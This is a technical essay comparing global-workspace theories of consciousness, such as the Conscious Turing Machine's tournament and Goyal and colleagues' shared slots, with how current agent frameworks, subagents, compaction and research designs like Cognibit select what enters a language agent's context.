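Lenore and Manuel Blum removed the central selector. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2021) defines a mathematical model called the Conscious Turing Machine. It has more than ten million processors and a short-term memory that holds one item, or chunk, at a time. The memory only stores and broadcasts this chunk. In *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024), they write that the machine does away with the "ill-defined Central Executive" of other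 workspace models.

At every tick of the machine's clock, each processor submits a chunk, which contains a short message and a weight. The weight can be positive or negative, and its size is the chunk's initial strength. The chunks then enter a knockout tournament on a binary tree, with the processors at the bottom and the short-term memory at the top. Wherever two branches meet, a tiny circuit holds a match. If the two sides have strengths *a* and *b*, the first wins with probability

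*a* / (*a* + *b*)

The circuit passes the winning chunk up with a new strength of *a* + *b*, the total strength of all the chunks in its part of the tree.

Suppose four chunks have strengths 8, 4, 3 and 1, and the first two meet in one match and the last two in another. The final is then between a chunk carrying 12 and one carrying 4.

| Initial strength | Chance of winning the first match | Chance of then winning the final | Overall chance |
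|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8/12 | 12/16 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 4/12 | 12/16 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4/16 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4/16 | 1/16 |

The 12s cancel for the first two chunks and the 4s for the others, so each chunk's chance of winning is its share of the total strength of 16. The same cancelling happens in a tree of any height and however the chunks are paired. For example, if the chunk of strength 8 first competes with the chunk of strength 1, its chance of winning is 8/9 × 9/16, which is again 1/2.

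This works only because the circuits pass the sum upward. If each winner kept its own strength instead, the strongest chunk would win about 51% of the time under the first draw and about 62% under the second, where its first match is easier.

*A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020) states the general rule that a chunk's position in the tree makes no difference if the function that scores the chunks is additive, meaning that the score a node passes up equals the sum of the two scores that came in. Strength is additive, but the size of the summed weights is not, because positive and negative weights can cancel. For example, suppose four chunks have weights +4, −4, +2 and +2. If the +4 chunk first meets the −4 chunk, the winner goes up with a score of zero and is certain to lose the final. If the +4 chunk first meets a +2 chunk instead, its overall chance of winning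 is 2/3 × 6/8, or 1/2.

A tournament gives weak candidates a chance to win, unlike a rule that always admits the strongest. In the disk-fault example with equal weights, the alarm scored 0.575 out of a total of 2.425 and lost every time under that rule. In a tournament it would win about 24% of the time and, if nothing else changed, would have a 93% chance of getting in at least once in ten rounds. But the strongest candidate would also often lose. A single urgent chunk of strength 1,000 would almost never beat ten million chunks of strength 1, so processors with nothing important to report have to submit chunks with strengths close to zero.

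Processors set their own weights, so one that set them too high would win too often. Blum and Blum therefore give every processor a learning algorithm that adjusts its behaviour using feedback from broadcasts, other processors and the outside world. The machine's goals affect the tournament only through the processors, which all receive each broadcast and can change what they submit next.

Blum and Blum illustrate this with someone who meets an acquaintance at a party and cannot remember her name. The question wins the tournament, and the machine broadcasts it to every processor. One processor submits that they met in a neuroscience class, and the machine broadcasts that too. Another submits that the name begins with S, and a third that T is more likely. Eventually, a processor submits "Tina" with high confidence. The machine finds the name without a central executive choosing which processor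 to ask. The model is a definition rather than a program with test results, so it shows that selection without an executive is coherent, but not that it works well.

### Competing to write to shared slots

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) built and tested a distributed contest in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*. They added a workspace, which is a small set of memory slots, to several kinds of neural network, including the transformer. The specialists are parts of the network, such as separate modules or the positions in a sequence. In each step, the specialists compete to write to the slots, and then all of them read from the slots.

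The writing step is

*M* ← softmax( (*M W*<sup>q</sup>)(*R W*<sup>e</sup>)<sup>T</sup> / √*d*<sub>e</sub> ) *R W*<sup>v</sup>

*M* holds the contents of the slots, one per row, and *R* holds the current states of the specialists. The network learns the matrices *W* in training and uses them to compute a query for each slot and a key and a value for each specialist. The query represents the kind of information the slot should receive, the key represents the kind the specialist can supply, and the value is what the specialist would write. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for every pairing of slot and specialist, and dividing by √*d*<sub>e</sub>, where *d*<sub>e</sub> is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a manageable range. After the softmax, each slot receives a blend of the values. A further gate then determines how much of its old content the slot keeps.

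Since the queries come from the slots, the workspace's current contents affect what gets in next. The specialists' own states also affect it, through their keys. The design therefore uses a single calculation to meet the strict condition that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set for selection.

With a plain softmax, four specialists with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 would contribute about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3% of a slot. Goyal and colleagues also tried a stricter version in which only the *k* specialists with the highest scores may write. With *k* = 2, the last two specialists would contribute nothing.

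The stricter rule had mixed effects. In one test, the network had to find an object at the end of a video in which other objects may have covered it. It was right 71.3% of the time with the plain softmax, 71.1% when only five specialists could write, and 70.8% with no workspace. These differences are too small to favour either rule. In another test, which involved predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles, the version that let two of four specialists write did best.

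The number of slots mattered much more. In a test with bouncing balls, Goyal and colleagues scored how well the network told the balls apart, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.28 without a workspace, 0.15 with two slots, 0.92 with five, 0.89 with eight and 0.35 with ten. A limited workspace can evidently help, but one that is too small can be worse than none. These results make capacity look like a more urgent design choice than how sharply to exclude the losers.

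### What a scheduler shares with a tournament

| Model | What specialists put forward | What settles the winner | Who compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-II | Offers to work on a hypothesis | Highest priority | One scheduler |
| LIDA | Coalitions of contents | Highest activation | One comparison, after many codelets have searched |
| Shanahan | Actions and expected images | Salience, which imagined outcomes can change | One comparator |
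| Conscious Turing Machine | Chunks with strengths | Chance, in proportion to strength | Many circuits, each of which sees two chunks |
| Goyal and colleagues | Keys and values | Match with each slot's query | Each slot separately |

The last column ranges from a single scheduler to millions of small circuits, but in every row the specialists propose the candidates themselves. Hearsay-II and the Conscious Turing Machine are at opposite ends on central control, yet in both a specialist can respond to something that no controller directed it to look for. Having one component decide what happens next therefore fits the workspace tradition, as long as the specialists can propose candidates.

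The selector's location still matters. A scheduler can use facts about the whole problem, such as which parts of a sentence already have a good explanation, whereas a circuit that only compares two chunks cannot detect that both repeat information the system already has. A scheduler is also easier to correct because its priorities are in one place, while in a tournament the same correction has to be made in every specialist that sets its own strength. But strict priorities can keep a weak candidate waiting forever, as happened to "Shaw and Marvin", while a lottery gives it a chance in every round.

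HWIM is the closest of these systems to an agent that calls its tools on demand, because its controller called specialists by name. But HWIM began processing each sentence with a scan that proposed words from the sound alone, so the controller started with a list of candidates it had not requested.

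## What agent frameworks in use leave to the orchestrator

Most developers who build agents today start from a framework, which is a library or hosted service that runs the loop of model calls and tool calls. In nearly all of these frameworks, a language model chooses which specialist runs. The model has less control over what enters its context, because the specialist writes a report and a program adds that report to the context.

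That program, the harness, does more than carry messages. In OpenAI's coding agent, it assembles the context, provides the tools and carries information from one interaction to the next (Kundel, 2026, *Codex, Behind the Harness*). Developers can also choose the specialist in code instead of leaving the choice to the model. *Agent orchestration*, a guide to OpenAI's toolkit, describes letting the model decide which agents run, fixing the order in code, or mixing the two.

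The example of the coding agent with the exposed password makes the designs easier to compare. Suppose each framework receives a request to fix the failing tests and has a security specialist available. The traces below follow from each framework's design, not from actual runs.

### A manager and its helpers

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a toolkit that runs inside a developer's own application. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends a pattern called "agents as tools" when a manager should stay in charge and use specialists for limited jobs. Our request would go like this:

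1. The request enters the manager's context.
2. The manager picks the testing agent and writes it an instruction. Whatever the manager leaves out, the testing agent does not get.
3. The testing agent runs the tests, reads files and writes an answer, which leaves out most of what it read.
4. The program adds the answer to the manager's context.

The security agent never runs, so the password never becomes a candidate. The manager can leave parts of the answer out of its reply to the user, but the whole answer is already in its context.

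Other frameworks offer the same arrangement. Amazon's Strands Agents framework recommends it for "creating a clear chain of command". LangGraph, which represents an agent's work as a graph of steps, has a supervisor pattern. In Microsoft's Magentic-One, an orchestrator writes a plan, records progress and assigns each step to a specialist.

### Handing over the conversation

The Agents SDK also offers handoffs, in which the specialist takes over and writes the next reply. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that each possible handoff is presented to the model as a tool, with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". The new agent normally receives the entire conversation so far. This gives it much more information than a helper that gets only an instruction, but agents that did not get the handoff receive nothing.

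Developers can attach a filter that edits the conversation before the new agent sees it. One ready-made filter removes all tool calls. If the agent that first took our request had opened the configuration file containing the password, this filter would drop the file's contents along with everything else the tools had returned, regardless of importance. The filter selects by type, and Tait and colleagues exclude fixed rules that ignore the evidence in this way.

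UK AISI, a British government institute, develops Inspect, a framework for testing AI models that also filters what specialists send back. UK AISI's *Multi Agent* describes a filter that adds only the specialist's last message to the shared conversation. None of the ready-made filters holds a competition, but developers can write their own, and one that scored every message and passed on the best three would be a competition by strength.

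In LangGraph's swarm pattern, there is no permanent supervisor, and the agent in control chooses which agent to hand over to next. Specialists still can't act until they are called. If the testing agent never hands over to the security agent, the password stays undiscovered, as it would if a manager never called the security agent.

### Subagents and the reports they write

Anthropic says that Claude chooses among subagents by reading a short description of each. In a 2025 version of its guide, Anthropic said the choice also depends on the request, the current context and the available tools. Developers who wanted Claude to use a subagent more often could put "use PROACTIVELY" or "MUST BE USED" in its description.

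Those capital letters make the security subagent more likely to run, whether the project contains a live password or nothing of interest. The developer has set the specialist's strength before it has found anything. This is the wrong kind of strength for a workspace, because in the competitions that Baars describes, a message gains strength from the support it attracts.

For the failing tests, Claude would probably pick a subagent whose description mentions tests. A subagent returns only a summary, so Anthropic recommends subagents for side tasks that would otherwise fill the main conversation with search results, logs and files. If the subagent comes across the password while investigating a failure, Claude won't know unless the summary includes it.

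So the subagent, rather than the orchestrator, makes the most important choice about content. It selects from existing contents, but they all belong to one specialist.

Anthropic's research system works this way on a larger scale. According to The Decoder, a lead agent plans a strategy and launches several search subagents in parallel, another subagent handles citations, and a memory module helps combine the results. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that the subagents explore different aspects of a question before "condensing the most important tokens for the lead research agent".

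Each subagent can judge importance only among its own findings, so the lead agent may miss findings that matter more than some it receives. Suppose one subagent's findings would score 9, 8 and 7 for importance on a common scale, another's would score 3, 2 and 1, and each subagent reports only its best. The lead agent receives the 9 and the 3, whereas a workspace with two places, open to all six findings, would have admitted the 9 and the 8. Anthropic's subagents can each report more than one finding, which reduces the problem, but they still have no common scale.

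OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a similar service, in which a "root" agent starts subagents that can start their own. In one example, three subagents review a proposed code change, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests. The root agent then reconciles duplicate or conflicting findings and ranks the results by priority.

This comes close to choosing among proposals. The security reviewer would have a good chance of finding the password, and its report could outrank the report on tests. But the developer's instructions asked for a security review, so the finding came from a specialist that had been called. Each subagent's final answer also goes straight to the agent that started it, so a low-priority finding can remain in the root agent's context even if it is left out of the review.

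### Mailboxes, teams and a shared conversation

OpenAI's subagents can send messages before they finish their tasks. The service gives agents six actions: start a subagent, assign it more work, send a message, wait for a message, interrupt another agent and list the agents. A subagent that found a live password could message the root agent at once, even if its task was to repair a test.

In this case a specialist offers content unasked, but only after an agent has started it. Messages go into a queue, and OpenAI describes no score that would let an urgent message displace a routine one. By default, only three subagents can work simultaneously, which limits how many specialists run but not how many of their messages get in.

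OpenAI's Agents API, a related service, also gives the main agent and its subagents a shared set of files. A subagent could write the warning in a file that any other agent can open. As with the earlier folder of unopened reports, the warning has no effect until some agent reads it.

Claude Code has "agent teams" as well as subagents. Anthropic explains that teammates, unlike subagents, share a task list, claim work from it and message one another directly. Osmani adds in *Claude Code Swarms* that each teammate is a complete Claude Code session with its own context, and that finishing one task can automatically unblock others that depend on it.

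The task list is somewhat like Hearsay-II's blackboard, where each change could make new specialists eligible to run. Agents that claim their own tasks also leave fewer decisions to the lead. But Osmani describes a list of tasks rather than partial answers, and mentions no scheduler that ranks the waiting tasks by how much each would help the whole project.

AutoGen, another Microsoft framework, has a type of group chat in which a model reads the conversation and picks the next speaker. Every agent receives every message. If a test failure printed the password, the security agent would see it, whereas a Claude subagent working on something else would not. But the security agent could not report the problem until the model picked it to speak. The model picks a speaker before that speaker has written anything, and the resulting message enters the conversation without competing against messages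 from other agents.

The five questions about selectors give these answers:

| Design | Do specialists offer content without a call? | Does a finding's strength affect whether it enters? | Does anything choose among contents? | Do losers stay out while the winner reaches many? | Does the current state affect the next choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents as tools | No | Only if the helper reports it | The helper, among its own findings | No, only the manager reads the report | Yes |
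| Handoffs | No | No, unless a custom filter measures it | A filter, if the developer adds one | No, only the next agent reads the conversation | Yes |
| Claude subagents | No | Only if the subagent reports it | The subagent, among its own findings | No, only the parent reads the report | Yes |
| OpenAI subagents | Yes, once started | Only if the sender reports it | The sender, among its own findings | No, messages go to named agents | Yes |
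| Claude agent teams | Yes, once started | Only if the sender reports it | The sender, among its own findings | No, messages go to named teammates | Yes |
| AutoGen group chat | No | Only if the speaker reports it | The speaker, among its own findings | Messages reach everyone, but none has to win | Yes |

The criterion in the last column is the easiest to meet, because in each design a model reads its context before choosing what happens next. None of the designs makes findings from different specialists compete for entry to a limited store.

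### Content that the orchestrator did not request

Frameworks also let information enter the context without going through the orchestrator. The most familiar source is the user, who in many agents can type a correction while the agent is working. The harness adds the correction to the conversation without the model deciding whether to include it.

Programs can use similar routes. Claude Code lets users attach a "hook", a program that runs automatically at a certain event, such as the end of a file edit, and can add its output to the model's context. A security scanner attached this way could report the password even though Claude never called it. Calling on demand is therefore a common default in agents, but developers can build alternatives.

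The scanner's report would enter without having to compete. That suits one important alarm but works less well for a hundred scanners, because all their reports would enter and the model would have to find the serious one among them.

Many agents use a program that automatically searches stored documents or memories and inserts the passages closest to the user's request into the context. Stored passages compete for a few places, but the program usually scores them by similarity to the request, which makes this a form of top-down attention. For example, a note about an exposed password would rank low when the request is about failing tests.

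OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes another way to keep content out of the context. In "programmatic tool calling", the agent runs several tool calls from code that filters and combines the results, so that only the relevant ones enter the context. The harness can also search for tools and load their descriptions when the agent needs them, so the list of specialists is filtered too.

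When code filters an agent's results, some results really do lose the competition, because they never reach the model. This is risky because the agent has to write the filter before it sees the results. A filter that keeps only lines containing the word "failed" would discard a warning about the password if the warning didn't use that word. Unlike the attention filters that Baars criticised, this one does save work, because it selects results without interpreting them.

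Monitors can override an orchestrator without informing it. Fan and Lan list guardrails, approvals and cancellation among the controls in the OpenAI Agents SDK, and interrupts among those in LangGraph. A guardrail might prevent harm by stopping an agent from publishing the code with the password in it, but stopping the run does not in itself place the reason in a workspace where specialists could act on it. Fan and Lan also point out that a guardrail constrains what an agent does but has no authority to change the agent's method.

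### What survives when the context fills up

When a long task fills the context, the harness shortens the conversation, a step called compaction. Results from different specialists do then compete for limited room, and some are dropped.

OpenAI lets developers set the length at which its servers compact a conversation, and uses 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) in an example. InfoQ (2026) reports that Codex also compacts a conversation when it exceeds a set length. Selection therefore happens when the conversation reaches a set length, rather than when something important arrives. If each tool result added 5,000 tokens, an agent with a 200,000-token threshold would admit about 40 results before it had to choose among them.

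It is hard to find out what the choice is based on. OpenAI says that compaction carries forward the most important earlier information and reasoning, but the result is encrypted and not meant to be human-readable. A developer therefore cannot read it to check whether the password warning is still there, but could test the agent by giving it the warning, letting its context fill up, and then asking about security problems.

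An earlier version of the process followed a partly visible rule, which a user quotes in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The process kept every message from the user word for word, and replaced the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with one encrypted item. It would therefore keep a user's "thanks" intact but could lose some or all of a scanner's report of a live password. Protecting the user's instructions makes sense, but this rule ranks content by source rather than importance.

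Compaction can affect which specialists remain available. If a developer adds a tool partway through a conversation, automatic compaction preserves the tool's description, but manual compaction does not. After manual compaction, the model cannot use the tool unless the developer supplies the description again.

Agents in a team do not compact their contexts jointly. In OpenAI's multi-agent service, the root agent and each subagent compact their contexts separately, so one may keep a warning that another loses. The agent that keeps it has no automatic way to tell the others.

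Compaction is more like attention than plain truncation is, because it is meant to keep what matters. Tait and colleagues require an overloaded workspace to prioritize instead of degrading arbitrarily, and compaction may well do this. But they also require a limit on what gets in during each cycle. Compaction works on content that has already been in the context, often for a long time, and has influenced the agent's decisions.

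### How the frameworks compare with older architectures

Fan and Lan's review covers ten older cognitive architectures, eight families of agent framework and 42 more specialised systems. They stopped collecting systems on 26 July 2026. To avoid matching systems by their labels, they recorded seven things about each mechanism: the information it uses, what controls it, what triggers it, what persists afterwards, how it handles failure, what it learns and how it manages resources.

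They then graded how fully a modern system implements each older mechanism:

| Grade | What the modern system has |
|---|---|
| D0 | A similar idea or name |
| D1 | An operation that a program can call for a similar purpose |
| D2 | Explicit components and stored information of the right kind |
| D3 | A trigger that carries out the control step automatically |
| D4 | Experience that changes how the control step works in future |

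A separate code records whether the modern system borrowed the mechanism or only resembles it, because a framework can have a shared store without any link to Hearsay-II or workspace theory.

One of Fan and Lan's tests is that a message bus, a channel that carries messages between parts of a system, counts as a global workspace only if contents compete for limited capacity and the system broadcasts the winner. OpenAI's mailboxes fail this test because messages go to named agents without competing. AutoGen's group chat meets the broadcast condition because it sends every message to everyone, but the messages don't compete.

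Hearsay-II received the lowest grade of the ten architectures, D2, based on its counterparts in the frameworks AutoGen and AgentScope. The other nine all have modern counterparts at D3 or D4, at least in specialised systems. AutoGen and AgentScope let later components see partial results, but according to Fan and Lan, they have neither a common measure of a partial solution's value nor a scheduler that uses such a measure to decide which specialist should contribute next.

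They explain the gap partly in terms of authority. In the design they propose, a language model only makes a proposal, and a separate "governor" decides what happens:

*a*<sub>t</sub> = *G*(*x*<sub>t</sub>, *p*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *p* is the model's proposal, *x* is the state of the whole system (including its goals, memory and remaining budget), *G* is the governor's rule, and *a* is the action it authorises. Fan and Lan find that current frameworks store much of *x*, but often leave *G* implicit in the developer's code or delegate it to another model call. An orchestrator that calls tools on demand makes the proposal and, unless a guardrail intervenes, also authorises it.

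The finding that a scheduler is missing is credible because it agrees with the designs traced above, but it rests on one person's coding. Fan and Lan acknowledge this and call their grades provisional. They planned for the second author to recode the D3 and D4 results, which would leave Hearsay-II's D2 unchecked. Their eight framework families also do not include Claude Code, whose shared task list is one of the closer matches to a blackboard, and they stopped collecting before OpenAI released the Agents API in September.

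### Scores for deployed assistants

Tait and colleagues scored assistants together with their tools and memory, using the six markers described earlier. Two of the markers bear directly on competition:

| System | Coordinated selection | Limited capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | Partial | Weak |
| GPT with tools | Partial | Weak |
| Claude with tools | Partial | Weak |
| Gemini with tools | Partial | Weak |
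| DeepSeek as deployed | Weak | Weak |

Adding tools raised the researchers' confidence in the selection score but not the score itself. Their confidence rose from low to high for GPT and Claude, and from low to medium for Gemini, because the companies document how tool calls work, while selection inside a model is hard to observe. The weak scores for capacity are consistent with the frameworks examined here, which let content in before making room for it.

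DeepSeek's score probably reflects missing information more than a missing selector. Tait and colleagues note that DeepSeek's report on its R1 model does not specify an assistant with tools and long-term memory, and that such claims need documentation. Their scale includes "indeterminate" for cases where limited access prevents a stable judgement, and that label seems to fit DeepSeek better than "weak". They also rate the independence of Claude's components as partial in the text but weak in the summary table. This rating does not affect Claude's score for selection, but the inconsistency is a reason to treat one-grade differences with caution.

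Documentation is good evidence that a route exists. If Anthropic's guide describes teammates who message one another, a specialist in that system can offer content unasked. A missing mention is weaker evidence that no route exists, because a company may leave features out of its documentation or change them within months. Source code helps where it is available, as with the Codex harness. Logs are of limited help because OpenAI encrypts the messages between agents in its multi-agent service and does not provide a full transcript of them in the Agents API.

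A manual also cannot establish how a model will use the routes it has. A subagent may be able to report a password but rarely do so, or an orchestrator may call the security scanner so regularly that the lack of competition makes little difference. Finding out requires running the agents on the same project with the same password in it and counting how often the warning gets through.

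## Language-agent designs that add competition

A few researchers have designed language agents around competition for access to the workspace, a feature that ordinary frameworks leave out. All the designs have candidates and a selector. It is harder to tell whether a candidate can win because it is strong, and whether the losing candidates stay out of the workspace.

### A bottleneck for Smallville

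Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from the Smallville agents and change only what they think workspace theory requires. They object that nothing limits what enters an agent's single memory file, the memory stream. The retrieval function limits only what leaves it. It ranks the entries by a weighted sum of importance, recency and relevance, and passes those near the top to the model.

Even if the model's prompt is counted as the workspace, the competition for access would be between entries in one store, with no separate specialists behind them. The retrieval function would control what enters the prompt and exclude most entries, but the memory stream handles perception, belief, desire and planning all together, which is their other complaint.

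Their remedy is to split the store into three modules that work in parallel:

- The perception module receives observations and rates the salience of each.
- The belief module rates the importance of each belief and draws new conclusions from old ones.
- The desire-and-plan module stores plans and does for desires what the belief module does for beliefs.

A central workspace forms plans, keeps them coherent, chooses actions and sends the results back to the belief module and the desire-and-plan module. The competition function outlined earlier controls what can enter the workspace. For illustration, the workspace might have 10 places for the most salient perceptions and 40 for the beliefs, desires and plans that rank highest on the same kind of weighted sum.

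Nothing in the design so far removes old contents, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add a refresh function, in two versions. The milder version scores the current contents in the same way as the candidates and discards any that fall below a threshold, such as the median score of the 50 new items. This makes old contents compete with new ones but does not fix the size of the workspace. For example, if half the old contents survived each time, the workspace would settle at about 100 items, with 50 leaving and 50 arriving. The stricter version ranks old and new contents together and keeps the top 50.

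An item's score falls as it ages, so recency partly serves the function that Baars assigned to feedback from the receiving specialists. But the score falls whether or not any specialist still has a use for the item.

### One function and ten reserved places

A single competition function does all this selecting, but I don't think that counts against the design. The function is the central comparator from the earlier thought experiment, with a more elaborate score. It runs on a timer, modules produce candidates without being called, and no component decides which module can contribute. If a security scanner fed the perception module, the exposed password could enter the workspace while the agent was busy with the tests.

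The password would need a high salience rating, though, and the perception module rates an observation by how relevant it is likely to be to the agent's later thinking. Bottom-up attention therefore depends on a forecast of what the agent will be thinking about. If the module predicted a long day of test repairs, it might give the password a low rating. A rating based on possible harm would handle surprises better.

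Because places are reserved, perceptions compete only with other perceptions, and beliefs compete only with desires, plans and other beliefs. In a quiet room, ten dull perceptions get in while the belief ranked 41st stays out. If 30 urgent alarms go off at once, 20 of them stay out while routine plans fill the other 40 places. But planning can never crowd out all perceptions, which is also the advantage of the second slot in the disk-fault example. A designer who wants dependable alarms will probably accept this tradeoff.

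The strict refresh function partly undoes this because it ranks everything together, so none of the ten perceptions has a guaranteed place. The quota only gets them into the final round, and the designer has to put salience on the same scale as the other scores.

A more serious weakness is that the language model supplies the ratings of importance and relevance, as it does in Smallville. The same model may also generate the candidates for all three modules, so it can influence the result by rating its own candidates.

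Suppose the belief module and the desire-and-plan module each hold 40 items, with importance spread evenly from 0 to 10, and importance alone decides which items get the 40 places. Each module gets 20. If the belief module rates everything two points too high, it gets 24 and the other gets 16. The Conscious Turing Machine has a learning algorithm to correct processors whose ratings are too high, but this design has no equivalent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call their changes technically trivial, which may be true of the code. Getting accurate scores from the modules could be much harder, and they did not build the agent to test this.

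### Global Workspace Agents, phase by phase

Shang leaves the final choice to a language model. Each cycle of Global Workspace Agents has four phases:

1. **Perceive and retrieve.** An Attention Agent reads the new input and the short-term memory, and lists one to three things worth recalling. The program looks them up in long-term memory.
2. **Think.** A Generator Agent writes several thoughts about the situation, each from a different angle. A Critic Agent gives each thought a whole-number score from −5 to +5 and a critique of one or two sentences.
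3. **Arbitrate.** The Meta Agent reads the thoughts, scores and critiques, and picks one thought by its number. It also decides whether to answer the user or think further.
4. **Update.** The program adds the winning thought to short-term memory. It then either starts another cycle or passes the thought to a Response Agent, which words the reply.

The Meta Agent's instructions are to identify the thought that "feels most true, complete, and worth expressing". Shang lets the Meta Agent overrule the scores because a model can detect nuances that a single number doesn't capture.

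Because one agent writes all the candidates, they could easily become repetitive. Shang counters this by adjusting the Generator's temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is:

*T* = *T*<sub>base</sub> + α*e*<sup>−β*H*</sup>

Here *H* is an entropy meant to measure how varied the agent's recent thoughts are. The constant α sets the largest increase in temperature, and β sets how quickly that increase shrinks as *H* rises. With invented values of 0.7 for *T*<sub>base</sub>, 0.5 for α and 2 for β, the temperature is 1.2 when *H* is 0 and about 0.77 when *H* is 1.

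The entropy formula groups past thoughts into clusters by meaning and calculates how evenly the latest thought is spread across them. This is an imperfect measure of variety, because a new thought that belongs clearly to a different cluster has as low an *H* as a repeated one. The temperature may therefore rise just when the agent has moved to a new idea.

There is a good case for calling this competition, because several candidates exist before the choice and only the winner joins the short-term memory that all the agents draw on in the next cycle. The Meta Agent picks a candidate by number, so it can't merge two thoughts into one sentence. The system discards the losing candidates, which none of the commercial frameworks does when several specialists report. The contents of the workspace also influence what the Generator writes and what the Meta Agent picks.

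The case for calling it supervision is that one agent writes all the thoughts from one context, so they differ in angle but draw on the same information. If no agent has opened the configuration file, none of the thoughts can include the password. Shang writes that agents activate themselves when a broadcast concerns them, but the published algorithm calls the Attention, Generator, Critic and Meta Agents in the same order every time. The Critic evaluates other agents' work but never proposes a candidate of its own. New information comes from the input or from a lookup that the Attention Agent requests.

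Both descriptions seem right to me, since the thoughts compete while the agents work under supervision. A designer could make specialists compete without changing the selector by replacing the Generator with several agents that each watch a different source, such as test results, security scans or disk logs. The Meta Agent would then choose among their proposals.

It could still ignore their strength. One could test whether it does by shuffling the Critic's scores and critiques among the thoughts and running the choice again. If the winner rarely changed, the evaluations would have very little effect on the choice. Shang reports no experiments.

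### CogniPair and the losers in the prompt

*CogniPair* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates speed dates between 551 agents, each modelled on a participant in a real speed-dating study. Every agent has five modules, for emotion, memory, planning, social norms and goals. All five process each message, so none has to wait for an orchestrator.

In the pseudocode, a salience calculator scores the five outputs and the highest score wins. The program broadcasts the winner to all the modules, which update themselves, and the cycle repeats until their outputs stop changing much or the cycle reaches a set limit. However, if any two modules conflict by more than a threshold, the program replaces the winner with a resolution of their conflict, even if neither had won.

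The more detailed account of the system gives a module's salience as

*s<sub>i</sub>* = α<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> β<sub>ij</sub> *f<sub>ij</sub>*

where α<sub>i</sub> is the module's baseline, each *f<sub>ij</sub>* is a feature drawn from the message, the conversation, the agent's personality and the workspace, and β<sub>ij</sub> is that feature's weight. A language model writes much of each module's output but does not hand in a score for it. In this account, however, the program calculates salience before the modules produce their outputs. The score then measures how useful a module is likely to be, and a surprising result cannot raise it. The pseudocode scores the outputs themselves, which is closer to what the theory describes.

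Ye and colleagues work through a message from someone who is nervous about a job interview the next day:

| Module | Salience | Weight after adjusting for conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Planning | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Memory | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Social norms | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Goal tracking | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Emotion has the highest salience, but the program still gives the model that composes the reply separate instructions from the emotion, planning, memory and social norms modules. Each set of instructions is labeled with its weight, such as "Contribution: 0.25". These labels affect the reply only through how the model interprets them.

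The reply opens by saying that nerves are normal. Most of the rest is advice from the planning module's list to review the main points, practise answers aloud, sort out the logistics and get some sleep. The planning module was the runner-up, yet it supplied most of the content. The reply is sensible, but a workspace with room for one winner would not have blended the modules' contributions this way.

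The agents were 72.5% accurate at tracking changes in what people wanted from a partner, compared with 61.3% for a system in which several agents debate. The two systems differ in many ways besides how they select content, so we cannot tell from this result whether the competition helped.

### Cognibit's threshold and coalitions

The successor to CogniPair is a social app in which users' digital twins talk to each other to see who might get along. *Cognibit* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five modules and specifies the contest between them more fully. Every tenth of a second, the program gives each module's output a salience score, adjusts the scores to a common scale and broadcasts the highest-scoring output if its score is at least 0.7. If none scores that high, the top three can try to form a coalition.

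In Cognibit, outputs join a coalition when the similarity of their contents is above 0.6. For instance, the emotion and social norms modules might both propose reassuring the other person, and their combined salience might pass the salience threshold when neither would alone. None of the other designs described here has coalitions. Cognibit's are narrower than the ones Baars had in mind, because a module can only support something that resembles its own output. Baars's grammar specialist can support "I scream" without having proposed it.

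If the coalition also falls short of the threshold, the program broadcasts nothing. It keeps the weak outputs in a buffer and blends them in proportion to their strength, so they can still affect the twin's behaviour.

Designers wrote the scoring formulas by hand. The emotion module's salience, for example, is

*S* = 0.2 + 0.8 × emotional intensity

so it reaches 0.7 when the intensity is 0.625. A tool that rates the sentiment of text feeds the emotion system. A language model could hardly be supplying the scores as the contest runs, because a call to the model takes about 2.4 seconds, or 24 cycles. The model reads the winning output in its prompt and writes what the twin says. It might influence later scores indirectly, by writing in a more emotional tone, but it cannot simply declare its own idea important.

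Hand-written scores have their own biases. The pseudocode for the cycle uses a different rule, which multiplies each module's confidence by a weight. The starting weights are 0.6 for planning and goal tracking, 0.5 for emotion and social norms, and 0.4 for memory. Ye and colleagues explain that the threshold of 0.7 on the common scale corresponds to roughly 0.3 before the adjustment. Without bonuses, the planning module therefore needs a confidence of about 0.5 to pass, and the memory module needs about 0.75. The developer's weights give some specialists an advantage in advance, as capital letters do in a subagent's description.

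Each successful broadcast raises the winning module's weight by 2%, up to a maximum of 2, which makes it more likely to win again. The planning module would go from 0.6 to the maximum after 61 wins. If the memory module's weight had not changed, a plan with a confidence of 0.2 would then tie with a memory of which the system was certain. LIDA also learns from its broadcasts, but a rule like this one can let a module that wins early by luck keep winning. Cognibit works against this by lowering the salience of repeated stimuli, which resembles the fading that Baars described.

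Ye and colleagues tested the parts of the workspace by removing them one at a time, with 500 simulated agents in each condition. They measured "engagement", a score from 0 to 7 based on how often, how deeply and how long the agents interacted.

| Version | Engagement | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5.8 | – |
| No competition by salience | 5.1 | −12% |
| Modules win in a fixed rotation | 4.7 | −19% |
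| A random module wins | 4.3 | −26% |
| No broadcast | 3.2 | −45% |

Removing the broadcast did much more damage than any change to the selector. This gives some support to the view that a shared store and a broadcast matter more than competition. The support is weak because no people took part, and Ye and colleagues caution that significant results are easy to obtain with simulated agents. They also did not test having a language model pick the winner, so the experiment does not show whether an orchestrator would have done better or worse than the salience rule.

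### How Tait and colleagues score these designs

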